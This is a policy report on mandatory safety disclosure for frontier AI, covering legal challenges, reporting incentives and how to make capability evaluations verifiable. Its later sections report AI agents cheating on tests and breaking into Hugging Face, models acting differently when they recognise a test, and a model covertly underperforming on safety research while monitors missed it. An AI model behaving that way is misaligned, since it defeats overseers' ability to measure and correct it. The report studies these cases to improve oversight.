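The clearest success comes from medicine. Drug companies used to publish trials that made a product look good and leave many of the others unpublished. A 2007 law requires them to register most trials in a public database before enrolling patients, and later to report the results there. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* (Zou, Becker and colleagues, 2018) examined 142 trials of 37 new neurological and psychiatric drugs. Companies registered 64% of the trials from before the law and all of those after it. The share with results in the database rose from 10% to 100%. Before the law, trials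 with positive results were about one and a half times as likely to be published in a journal as those without. After it, companies published every trial, whatever the result.

The study had no control group, and leading medical journals had begun to require registration in 2005, so the law may not explain all of the improvement. These trials also supported applications to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which gave the companies a strong reason to satisfy the agency.

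Compliance is much worse across medicine as a whole. Clinical Trials Arena's *FDA cracks down on sponsor and researchers failure to publish trial data* reports an FDA analysis in which 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the law had no results in the database. The agency can seek fines of more than $10,000 a day. But according to McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*, it has sent only 232 preliminary warnings and eight formal notices since 2013, and has fined nobody. In March 2026 it wrote to more than 2,200 companies and researchers, but its announcement (FDA, 2026) describes even these messages as seeking voluntary compliance. Compliance with the AI laws could also be poor if regulators are reluctant to impose the fines.

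Trial registration is valuable because researchers have to state what they will measure before they know the results. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of heart disease treatments. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published later. Registration may explain part of the drop, because it makes it harder to search the data afterwards for an outcome that looks good. It also lets outsiders catch inconsistencies. *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications* (Talebi, Redberg and Ross, 2020) reports at least one discrepancy between the ClinicalTrials.gov entry and the journal article in 74% of recent late-stage trials in leading journals.

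AI developers could register their tests for dangerous capabilities in the same way, stating in advance how they will run each test and what result would alarm them. The American state laws require companies to describe their thresholds, but not to file a plan for each test. A company could therefore still run five versions of a test and report only the most reassuring result.

Aviation combines compulsory reporting of accidents with a confidential system for lesser incidents. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, and all 92 people on board died. A United crew had nearly made the same mistake six weeks earlier, and United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. Since 1976, pilots and others in aviation have been able to report such near misses to NASA, which has no power to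 punish them and removes their names. The aviation regulator usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. These protections do not cover accidents or crimes.

Nobody knows how many crashes this system has prevented, because flying has become safer for many other reasons too. AI companies also need to learn from one another's near misses, and their staff might report more if they had similar protection. But pilots have an unusually strong reason to report dangers because they are on the plane. An AI company's managers will rarely be among the people its model harms, so the success of a voluntary system in aviation is weak evidence that one would work for AI companies.

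### Lessons from tobacco, oil and the early internet

The experts whom Governor Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047 relied more on history than on studies like these. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., June 2025) described how tobacco companies' own research had confirmed that smoking was harmful while the companies paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. The first warning required on American cigarette packets, in 1966, was a single line saying that smoking "may be hazardous". In 1998 the companies agreed to a legal settlement that would cost them more than $200 billion over 25 years.

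The oil industry behaved similarly. In 1968 a report for its American trade association linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures and melting ice caps, and ExxonMobil's researchers later forecast global warming fairly accurately. The industry continued to emphasise doubt in public. Bommasani and colleagues think independent assessment of the risks could have given governments the evidence to act sooner.

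Bommasani and colleagues use the example of the internet to argue that timing matters. Its designers built it for a small community of people who trusted one another, although researchers were already warning about security in the 1970s. In 1988 a student released a program that spread out of his control to between 5% and 10% of connected computers within a day. By then the insecure design was hard to replace. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that governments should require AI companies to publish information, and have outsiders verify it, before practices become fixed. They add that they do not attribute the tobacco companies' motives to AI companies.

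These cases show that a company can withhold damaging knowledge for decades, but they are weaker evidence that a disclosure law would have prevented the harm. Doctors had published strong evidence against smoking by the early 1950s, so lobbying and public relations, as well as secrecy, caused much of the delay. Bommasani and colleagues accept that transparency alone is not enough. The successes they cite are seat belts, building codes and pesticide regulation, which all regulate the product itself. Seat belts save thousands of American lives a year because the law requires carmakers to install them, and a duty to publish crash statistics might never have achieved that. These examples support going beyond disclosure at least as much as they support disclosure.

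### Protecting companies that are candid

Bommasani and colleagues also argue that disclosure, if outsiders verify it, can start a "race to the top" in safety that benefits responsible companies. But when disclosure is voluntary, a developer can lose revenue by admitting a flaw. Suppose two developers discover the same serious flaw in their models and only one discloses it. Customers would pay $100 for a model without the flaw and $60 for one with it, and they think the silent developer's model has a 20% chance of having it. The silent developer can charge $92, while the other can charge only $60 for a model that is no worse.

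If the law makes both developers disclose, both can charge only $60, and the advantage of silence disappears. They also have more reason to fix the flaw. A silent developer that fixed it and proved it had done so could raise its price by only $8, but after compulsory disclosure the same repair would raise the price by $40. As in the game between two companies, the rule has to bind both. This may be one reason OpenAI asked California for reporting duties that would also cover its rivals.

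The calculation assumes that customers care about the flaw. If it endangers only other people, both models sell for $100 before and after disclosure, and the law creates no commercial reason to repair them. Disclosure then helps only if the information reaches someone else who can act on it.

### Who reports, who receives and who acts?

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, the 2024 proposal for warning defenders about dangerous capabilities, is mainly about this last step. It uses the term "finders" for the people who discover a capability, who could be the developer's staff, government testers or independent researchers. The law would require some reports, and finders could make others voluntarily. Congress would choose the government office that receives all the reports and alerts the defenders.

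Each kind of danger would have a lead agency, because otherwise a report about, say, a model that deceives its operators might reach an office where nobody is responsible for handling it. AI companies could respond to a warning by adding safeguards, and cloud companies could tighten security and keep records of who uses their computers. In one of the proposal's scenarios, someone improves a freely available biological design tool so that it gives real help designing pathogens. Nobody can withdraw the tool, but early reports let the government follow its progress and gradually develop countermeasures.

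California's incident rule applies after something has gone wrong. The coordinated scheme would start earlier, when a finder first has evidence that a model could do something dangerous. Unlike publication, it would not depend on customers caring and would not immediately reveal to attackers what the model can do.

The scheme would need a clear definition of what to report. Many of the experts interviewed for the proposal thought existing definitions were too vague. With vague definitions, companies might report almost everything to avoid liability and overwhelm the coordinator, or report too little for fear that legal protections would not cover them. The proposal also built on reporting requirements in a 2023 executive order that the government has since rescinded, so the compulsory part would now need a new legal basis. Finally, the proposal assumes that good tests exist or soon will,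 but even a well-run warning system cannot pass on a danger that nobody has found.

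## What are the objections to compulsory disclosure, and how strong are they?

Some AI companies, investors and libertarian groups think compulsory disclosure laws demand too much, while some AI safety advocates think they demand too little and give legislators an excuse to avoid harder decisions.

### Can a state make a company speak?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects the right of people and companies to stay silent as well as to speak. If a state orders an AI company to publish something, the company can ask a court to block the order. The result depends heavily on which legal test the court applies.

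*First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains that a law dictating what someone must say normally faces strict scrutiny. The state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest, which it rarely can. Laws regulating commercial speech, such as advertising, face intermediate scrutiny, which requires them to directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.

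The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court case about an Ohio lawyer. He had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Court held that a state may make a business publish "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the requirement reasonably serves a substantial interest and is not unduly burdensome.

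Most factual disclosure laws used to pass the *Zauderer* test, which applies only to uncontroversial information. But in 2018 the Supreme Court refused to apply it to notices that California required in crisis pregnancy centres, because abortion was controversial. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled for the social media company X Corp. against a state law that made platforms report how they handled hate speech, misinformation and similar content. The court decided that these reports were not commercial speech and applied strict scrutiny, but suggested that California could still make a company publish its existing moderation policies.

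On 9 November 2026 the same court ruled on two California climate laws, the first of their kind in the country according to *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws* (Stempel, 2026). According to *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (Morrison Foerster, 2026), the court let the state require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. But it held that California probably could not make them report their suppliers' emissions or assess their financial risks from climate change. Such assessments require predictions about uncertain events, and the court thought they forced companies to express value judgements on a politically contested subject. The ruling is preliminary, so both sides can still present evidence at trial.

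The Ninth Circuit is also considering xAI's challenge to AB 2013, a California law that is separate from SB 53 and makes AI developers publish a high-level summary of their training data. In March 2026 District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block AB 2013 while the case continues. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reprints much of the decision. Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people choose between models, and wrote that it "strains credulity" to suggest no consumer could use them. But he applied intermediate scrutiny instead of *Zauderer*, and saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win.

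According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), the Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November, and one judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by 28 November, and the law remains in force. Not all free-speech advocates side with xAI. The Knight Institute, which litigates for free expression, filed a brief asking the court to apply a relaxed test to laws that give the public accurate information about products (Knight Institute, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026).

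These cases suggest which parts of SB 53 are safest from legal challenge. A model's release date, the result of a test and the time of an incident are facts about the company's own product, much like its emissions. A summary of catastrophic risks is more vulnerable because it predicts uncertain events. But it concerns a product the company sells, so it is more closely tied to commerce than a forecast of how climate change will affect a business. The safety framework falls in between. Most large developers already had one, but the law also requires a company without one to write one covering ten prescribed subjects.

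Requiring companies to file with a regulator instead of publishing weakens the free-speech objection but does not remove it. In 2011 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard a challenge from Full Value Advisors, an investment adviser that did not want to give the Securities and Exchange Commission a list of its holdings. According to Hedge Fund Law Report, the court found that mandatory disclosure to the commission violated neither the adviser's free speech nor its property rights. But in another 2024 case, the Ninth Circuit blocked a California rule that made online services report on the risks their products posed to children, although the reports would have gone to the attorney general on request and stayed confidential. The court objected that the rule made businesses "opine on" harm to children, so courts may block a requirement to give an opinion even when the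 opinion stays confidential.

The free-speech objection may even push states towards stricter regulation. In the climate case, the court observed that California could have regulated emissions directly. Similarly, a state that cannot make a company publish its opinion of a danger may still be able to make it run a specified test and report the result, because running a test is conduct and the result is a fact. The greatest uncertainty is the xAI appeal. If the court applied strict scrutiny even to factual summaries of training data, most of what the three state laws require companies to publish would be at risk, though the ruling would not affect the EU's rules.

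### Does disclosure help attackers and rivals?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard" for the risk that true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. A full account of a dangerous-capability test might contain several, such as the prompts that bypassed a model's safeguards or the stage of making a weapon where the model's advice helped most. Even if a company disclosed only that a model had a dangerous capability, attackers would learn that it was worth trying to exploit, and thieves would learn which model to steal.

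Redaction, which means removing sensitive passages before publication, works when the dangerous details are separate from the main result. Tiered disclosure gives different readers different versions. After a virology trial, for example, the public could learn how many people took part, how much the model helped them and whether the result crossed the company's threshold. A regulator could also see the tasks, the prompts and the mistakes the model corrected. DNA manufacturers might need only a list of sequences to watch for.

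*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) proposes a similar division among government, other developers and independent experts. The experts, from universities and civil society, would receive key information and advise developers and officials. This would help a regulator that has the legal power to demand a biology report but no staff who can judge it.

How long a weakness should be kept secret depends on whether anyone can fix it, a point Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe made about AI research in a 2020 paper. A software maker can often fix a flaw in weeks, after which publication mainly helps defenders. The human immune system can't be patched like software, so details about pathogens may need to stay confidential for years. A single disclosure rule for all dangerous capabilities would either reveal too much about biology or withhold too much about hacking.

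Companies also fear that disclosure will expose their trade secrets to rivals. In its request to block AB 2013, xAI said the law would "eviscerate" trade secret protection, according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026). xAI later argued that even a partial list of sources could show competitors what data to collect. California replied that the law requires only high-level descriptions, and that xAI had not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal.

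The objection that disclosure helps rivals is much weaker for SB 53. A competitor may learn something useful from a list of data sources, but little from the news that a model failed a safety test. However, the methods testers use to bring out a model's best performance could also improve a rival's product, though a regulator can receive those methods in confidence.

Confidential tiers make it easier for companies to hide embarrassing information, because outsiders cannot tell whether a removed detail was dangerous or just unflattering. Somebody independent therefore has to see the original. No arrangement rules out leaks, and each extra recipient adds to the risk.

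### Does a duty to report reward ignorance?

Because a company can report only what it knows, a duty to report test results gives it a reason not to test if bad results lead to delays, lawsuits and bad publicity. The economists Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1985 that compulsory disclosure can backfire in this way. When disclosure is voluntary, buyers assume that a silent seller has tested its product and is hiding a bad result, so the seller might as well test. When the law makes sellers disclose whatever they know, buyers can believe that a silent seller hasn't tested, so a seller may prefer not to.

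Suppose a test costs $2 million and has a 30% chance of revealing a danger. If the company must report the danger and then delay its model, it loses $100 million. The expected cost of testing is therefore $2 million plus 30% of $100 million, or $32 million. A company that cares only about its profits will skip the test unless it expects to gain at least that much from knowing the result.

A duty to test changes the calculation because a regulator can easily notice a missing report. If the company is certain to be caught, any fine above $32 million makes testing the cheaper choice. Protecting honest reports also helps. If a company that reported promptly had time to repair the problem in confidence and faced no penalty for the discovery itself, a bad result might cost it only $40 million. The expected cost of testing would then fall to $14 million, so a smaller fine would be enough.

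SB 53 does little of this. It requires companies to describe their approach to testing but does not require any particular test, and its maximum fine of $1 million is far below either figure. According to Counsel Stack's copy of the law, it also encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller models but offers them no immunity for doing so.

There is a precedent for such an offer. American chemical companies must tell the Environmental Protection Agency when they learn that a substance poses a substantial risk. In 1991 the agency capped the fines for companies that submitted overdue reports, and those companies handed over more than 10,000 studies. The response shows that limited leniency can bring out a lot of information, and that the duty had worked badly without it.

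But a regulator can be too lenient. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reviews reporting in nine safety-critical industries and treats learning and accountability as separate benefits. People report more when they don't fear punishment, but someone harmed by a model reasonably wants the company to answer for it. The Federation of American Scientists has published a proposal for a voluntary incident hub, modelled partly on aviation's confidential reporting system, that would favour learning. A law could combine the two by protecting the act of discovering and reporting an incident while still punishing earlier recklessness.

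The definition of an incident can also discourage investigation. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) found it unclear whether the Hugging Face breach met California's definition, partly because public accounts did not show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. If a report is due only when a model has deceived its developer, a company that never examines its models' reasoning will have less to report than one that does. Raw incident counts can similarly make companies that monitor more look worse. OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times, and a rival that reported no such cases would look safer even if it had not monitored its agents at all. Reports should therefore state how much of the models' activity the company monitored.

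Even a strict duty to test does not ensure good tests. A company that wants a reassuring result can run a weak test, which is much harder to detect than a missing one.

### Does it protect the largest companies?

Reporting has fixed costs, which take a larger share of a small company's income. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025) argues that many state AI bills, including proposals in California and New York, impose complex and costly administrative processes. Perault and Ramaswamy both work for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in AI start-ups. An R Street Institute column, *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry*, adds that such rules favour companies with powerful lobbyists. ChatGPT largely wrote the column's warning about "heavy compliance burdens", and the columnist endorsed it, but the column gives no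 figure for those burdens.

Published cost estimates mostly concern other kinds of AI regulation. A 2021 study for the European Commission, led by the Brussels think tank CEPS, estimated that a company needing a quality management system to sell high-risk AI products in the EU would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. Even the higher setup cost is less than 0.1% of $500 million, the revenue at which the full American duties begin.

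A frontier developer's reports require more expensive specialists, so suppose the work takes ten people who cost $500,000 each. The total of $5 million would be 1% of revenue for a company at the threshold, but only 0.01% for one with revenue of $50 billion. Still, a cost of 1% of revenue is unlikely to keep out a competitor that can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run.

The objection is stronger in Europe, which has no revenue test. For a start-up with a model above 10^25 FLOP and sales of $20 million, the same team would cost a quarter of its revenue. Specialist time may also be scarcer than money. A company with five safety researchers loses a fifth of its capacity for safety research if one of them spends the year on reports.

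Some filings may not be worth even a small cost. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* supports SB 53 but criticises its quarterly summaries of internal risk assessments, which large developers must file even when nothing has changed. A short statement that nothing material had changed would save most of the work and still expose the company to a penalty if the statement was false.

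The risk of entrenching large companies grows when a law requires more than reports. If it required a licence, or compliance with standards the largest companies had helped to write, those companies could shape the rules to suit themselves. Smaller rivals could therefore be suspicious that OpenAI now wants a stronger SB 53. But OpenAI opposed the law before its own agents broke into Hugging Face, and learning from that incident would explain the change at least as well as a wish to hold back competitors.

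### What if a company publishes a weak plan and follows it?

The advocacy group ARI calls SB 53 a good first step but "woefully inadequate" as a national standard. A large developer could comply by truthfully announcing that it does "essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks". If the developer found that a model already on sale posed a substantial catastrophic risk, SB 53 would not require it to reduce the risk. A company could also abandon a promise by publishing a new version of its framework with an explanation.

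ARI also objects that the law provides no systematic way to verify what companies report, doesn't let an agency update the rules, and gives no authority to act in an emergency. It preferred the version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature first passed, which barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. New York dropped that rule when it brought the act closer to California's law. Illinois has since addressed the lack of verification by requiring annual audits.

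Defenders of narrow disclosure reply that nobody yet knows enough to write good standards. Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, likes SB 53 because it leaves room for experiment and collects the information needed to write better rules. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative American Enterprise Institute, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. The American law firm Akerman compares Illinois's law to securities regulation, which makes companies disclose facts about themselves and leaves investors to judge them.

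AI disclosure lacks the shared standards and independent audits that let investors compare two companies' accounts. Two AI companies can define a dangerous capability differently, test for it differently and both report that their model is below the threshold. The victims of a misused model may also never have chosen to use it, whereas investors who misjudge a company lose their own money.

The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider have made the broadest case against mandated disclosure, in a 2011 article and their book *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014). They argue that it is one of the most common and least successful forms of regulation. It works only if lawmakers demand the right information, companies provide it clearly, and people notice, read, understand and use it. People usually fail at the later steps because they face hundreds of disclosures, most of them about decisions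 they would rather not study. Lawmakers often respond to failure by requiring more disclosure, which makes the overload worse.

This is a strong objection to relying on ordinary users, few of whom will read a 244-page system card. Ben-Shahar and Schneider mainly have in mind ordinary people facing complex and unfamiliar choices. The objection applies less to regulators, journalists, researchers and rival companies, who read such disclosures as part of their work. The Midas Project, a small watchdog group, read OpenAI's framework closely enough to accuse the company of breaking it.

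The political argument against compulsory disclosure is harder to answer. Disclosure costs the state little and offends few people, so legislators can require it and say they have dealt with the problem. Pozen, a law professor at Columbia University, writes of transparency law's "ambivalent legacy". American reformers once promoted openness to make government stronger and fairer, but much of its later support came from people who wanted to reduce other forms of regulation.

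ARI and the defenders of SB 53 disagree less about the law than about what should follow it. Reason Foundation warns that if the reports become a routine formality, legislators may turn to stricter measures. ARI thinks legislators will need some of those measures anyway. A state law that other states can improve on is a reasonable experiment, but a federal law with the same text that overrode state laws would stop states from requiring more, and Congress might take years to strengthen it.

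### Is it too early, and should the states wait for Congress?

R Street's columnist wants government to regulate AI "as little as possible", because officials know less than the companies and their rules lag behind the technology. This objection is strongest against detailed technical standards, which can force every company to use the wrong method if they are mistaken. A mistaken reporting rule mostly wastes time, and the state can repeal it once it learns that the reports are useless. Waiting to require reports can also leave incidents unrecorded, so they cannot inform later rules. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues observe that risks which were hypothetical when SB 53 passed have since been documented.

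SB 53's history gives the critics some support. Legislators had to guess in 2025 what a serious incident would look like, and it is unclear whether their definition covers the most prominent incident of 2026. But the companies disclosed the attack despite this uncertainty, and California now knows what to clarify. A definition that an agency can update would be better than a fixed definition or none.

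Another objection is that each state could write its own rules. In 2025 Reason Foundation worried about bills in New York and Michigan that used different thresholds from California's. New York and Illinois later adopted California's definitions, so the conflict has been smaller than the foundation feared.

*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests using an existing platform for financial regulators to share confidential safety reports securely between states. If other states accepted a report filed with New York, companies might not need to file it several times.

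Perault and Ramaswamy also object on constitutional grounds. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between states, and courts have inferred that a state may not burden that commerce excessively, even if Congress has passed no law on the matter. Such challenges became harder in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld California's welfare standards for pork, although most of the affected farms were in other states. SB 53 also regulates many companies within California, where the law firm Mintz (2025) counts 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies. Illinois has fewer local developers, so its law may be easier to challenge.

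The federal campaign against state AI laws began in Congress with a proposed ten-year moratorium, which the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill in July 2025. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws, including any that might unconstitutionally compel companies to disclose information. The order threatened some of the broadband funding of states with burdensome laws and asked for a proposal for a national law to override those laws.

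Although an executive order cannot repeal a state law, political pressure can stop a bill from passing. Early in 2026, Republican legislators in Utah were advancing a bill on safety plans, incident reports and whistleblowers. The White House called it "unfixable", according to the Washington Examiner's *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation* (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* nevertheless describes an emerging consensus among the states on published safety frameworks, with bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as well as the three laws.

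Congress has not passed a national framework, but all three states have prepared for one. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that companies may meet certain state duties by following a substantially equivalent federal standard. One candidate is the *AI Incident Reporting Act*, a House bill that would require some developers to report to the Secretary of Commerce.

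The complaint about conflicting laws therefore supports a single national disclosure duty rather than no duty at all. If Congress replaced the state laws with an equivalent duty, companies would need only one set of reports. Overriding the state laws without replacing them would also remove the inconsistency, but it would remove most of the information too.

### Objections to any duty and objections to a design

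Only two of these problems come with every disclosure duty. Any report takes money and expert time, and any record of a dangerous capability can leak. The reporting burden is small for companies that can afford to train frontier models. Leaks can be serious, but the company will usually hold the same information anyway, so they are a reason to collect less of the most sensitive detail and protect it better. If the courts sided fully with xAI, free speech could become a third general obstacle, though mainly to publication.

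Lawmakers can answer most of the other objections by changing the design, but each change has a price.

| Objection | Change that would help | Price of the change |
|---|---|---|
| The state may not compel opinions | Require test results and other facts | The public learns less about what the company expects to go wrong |
| Details help attackers and rivals | Give full reports only to officials and selected experts | Everyone else must trust those readers |
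| Reporting rewards ignorance | Require tests and protect prompt, honest reports | Companies may escape some penalties they deserve |
| Small companies bear the heaviest burden | Exempt them below a revenue or spending threshold | A small company with a dangerous model may escape |
| A weak plan is enough to comply | Set minimum standards | Officials may choose the wrong standards |
| Rules become outdated or conflict | Create a national duty that an agency can update | One agency's mistakes apply everywhere |

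The changes can also conflict. Confidential filing is safer and probably easier to defend in court, but it deprives the public of the evidence it needs to see whether officials are acting on what they know. Time limits on confidentiality would ease that conflict. A company could file the full report at once and publish most of it on a fixed date, withholding only the passages it had persuaded the regulator were still dangerous.

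## What makes a capability evaluation checkable by outsiders?

A law can make a company publish the result of a safety test, but outsiders can learn very little from a score alone. To verify it, they need enough detail from the company to judge the test, enough access to the model to repeat the test, and evidence that the tested model is the one the company uses or sells. The tasks must also be ones the model did not see in training. Few published evaluations of frontier models, if any, meet all four conditions.

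### One test, step by step

Suppose a company tests whether its model could help novices develop a biological weapon by giving it 50 multiple-choice questions about laboratory experiments that went wrong. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar test to illustrate its standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations.

A test for a dangerous capability starts from a threat model, a description of who might cause the harm and what they lack. In the example from McCaslin and colleagues, the threat is a small group with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000, for whom specialised laboratory technique is a major obstacle. Troubleshooting questions test whether a model could give the group the advice an expert could. They are an imperfect test, because picking the right answer from a list is much easier than rescuing a real experiment.

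The threshold is 60%, which is what science undergraduates score. A model that does worse on such an easy test very probably lacks the dangerous skill, so a low score can "rule out" the capability. A high score is only weak evidence that the model has the skill, and calls for further tests. A high score on a very hard test could "rule in" a capability. As models improve, they pass the easy tests, and a company then needs slower and more expensive evidence to show that they lack the skill.

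Suppose the model answers 28 of the 50 questions correctly, or 56%, and the tester clears it. Five of the answers marked wrong were refusals caused by the model's safety training. An equally honest tester might use a version without that training, which answers three of those five correctly. The score would then be 31 out of 50, or 62%, and the second tester might not clear the model. Clearer instructions or more time to reason could also raise the score.

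The question format also affects the score. With four options per question, a model that can answer 47% of the questions and guesses the rest will score about 60%, compared with about 47% without the options. A threshold chosen for one format therefore does not carry over to the other. OpenAI converted a published test, ProtocolQA, from multiple choice to open-ended questions when it evaluated its o3 model, because that format is harder and more realistic.

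Scores also mean little without a human baseline. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published in 2025, expert virologists with internet access averaged 22% on questions from their own specialities, and o3 scored 44%. Without the experts' average, a reader could mistake o3's score for a poor result. But a baseline can be too low if the testers recruited the wrong people or gave them no reason to try hard.

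Finally, testers may count attempts differently. A model that succeeds at a task 10% of the time has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries. A hacker can usually see at once whether an attack has worked, so the chance of at least one success is the relevant figure. But a novice in a laboratory may be unable to pick out the one good answer in ten, so the average success rate matters more. The right scoring method depends on the threat model, and a report that omits either one is hard to interpret.

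### What can the numbers support?

Even if the two testers agreed on everything else, 50 questions would be too few to compare the model with the undergraduates reliably. A 95% confidence interval is the range of true abilities that fit the result reasonably well. For 28 correct answers out of 50, it runs from about 42% to 69%, so the model could be well below the undergraduates or well above them. If the model still scored 56%, the test would need about 600 questions for the whole interval to fall below 60%.

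*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), recommends that almost all evaluations report uncertainty intervals. In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has an interval of 74% to 89%, so a rival's score of 87 may not show that the rival is better. A safety threshold also needs a rule about which end of the interval counts. If the aim is to rule out a danger, the upper end should have to fall below the threshold. Under that rule, a score of 28 out of 50 would not clear the model.

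A test with no successes can look more conclusive than it is. Suppose a model tries to break into a network 50 times and always fails. If its true success rate is *p*, the probability of 50 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^50. That probability falls to 5% when *p* is about 5.8%, which is the 95% upper bound on the success rate. The model could therefore still succeed about once in every 17 attempts. When every attempt fails, dividing three by the number of attempts gives approximately the same bound. To bring the bound below 1%, the tester needs 299 attempts without a success, because 0.99^299 is just under 5%. If one attempt succeeds, the tester needs 473 attempts in total.

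A 1% success rate matters when attackers can run a model as often as they can pay for, because a thousand attempts would produce about ten break-ins. Running 299 attempts is practical if each is a short question, but a long hacking exercise can take hours and a lot of computation every time.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent and made under the right conditions. Repeating an attack on one network 299 times reveals little about other networks. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, addresses this problem in its report AI 800-3. The report distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's questions from its accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. It estimates the second with a statistical model that accounts for differences in question difficulty. NIST tried the method on 22 frontier models and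 three common benchmarks, and found that it often measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

Uplift trials come closer to the real threat, but they need many participants. Suppose 6 of 30 novices complete a harmless laboratory task without the model, and 12 of another 30 complete it with the model's help. The 95% interval for the difference in success rates runs from about minus 3 to plus 43 percentage points, so the trial can't rule out that the model made no difference. With 120 people in each group and the same proportions, the interval would be 9 to 31 points.

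### When the setup changes the result

More attempts reduce random error, but they don't correct for a test that systematically understates what a model can do. A recent example is ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% in the standard one, according to the organisers, ARC Prize (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*). If ARC-AGI-3 measured a dangerous capability and the threshold were 80%, the choice of setup would determine whether the model crossed it.

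A test for dangerous capabilities should report a model's score under a standard setup, which allows a fair comparison between models. It should also report the best score testers can get, because a capable attacker would use a better setup if one existed. The report should state how much computation the testers allowed, since the AI Security Institute has found that agents succeed more often at hacking tasks when they can use more computation.

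Testers can also overdo elicitation. If they adjust their instructions until the model passes a particular set of questions, they may be measuring how well the instructions fit those questions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes. The network, which brings together the testing bodies of nine countries and the European Union, advises splitting the tasks into three sets: a handful to see how the model behaves, 70% to 80% to improve the setup, and the remaining 20% to 30% to be used only once, for the final score. With 50 questions, the last set would have 10 to 15, which makes the shortage much worse.

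A model can look less capable than it is if another company hosts it and runs a compressed version or limits how much text it can take in. To catch this, the International Network suggests a quick check against the developer's published scores before the main test. Models can also earn points without doing the task, for example by finding the answers online or removing a check that would have failed. Most of OpenAI's agents cheated in the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and only someone who read the transcripts would have known how to interpret their scores.

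The hardest error to correct arises when a model recognises a test and behaves differently. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports more signs of this than in the previous model, according to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026). The AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (October 2026) describes a replay of a test in which a Claude model had attacked a real software project. Newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested. They may be safer, or they may have attacked less because they suspected a test. Searching transcripts for such remarks will miss some cases, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

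A model could also perform below its ability without disclosing it. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of graded items when the tasks were presented as safety research, and about 16% when matched tasks were presented as capabilities research. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the difference. Testers can therefore no longer assume that a frontier model is always performing at its full ability, although these tasks did not test for dangerous abilities.

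As partial remedies, testers can make tests more realistic, compare test results with behaviour in ordinary use, or train a copy of the model on examples of good work and see whether its score jumps. Making tests more realistic carries its own risks, as the AI Security Institute found when it gave agents internet access. Most of the other remedies require more access than outsiders usually get. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) still calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

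### What should a report include?

Readers can spot many of these problems if the company describes its test fully. STREAM, a standard that McCaslin and colleagues wrote after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society, lists 28 criteria for such a description, in six groups.

| Part of the test | What the report should give | What readers could otherwise miss |
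|---|---|---|
| **Threat** | The danger it concerns; scores that would rule it in or out; a sample question | The test has little to do with the danger |
| **Tasks and scoring** | Number and type of tasks; how graders worked and how far they agreed | The grading was lenient or unreliable |
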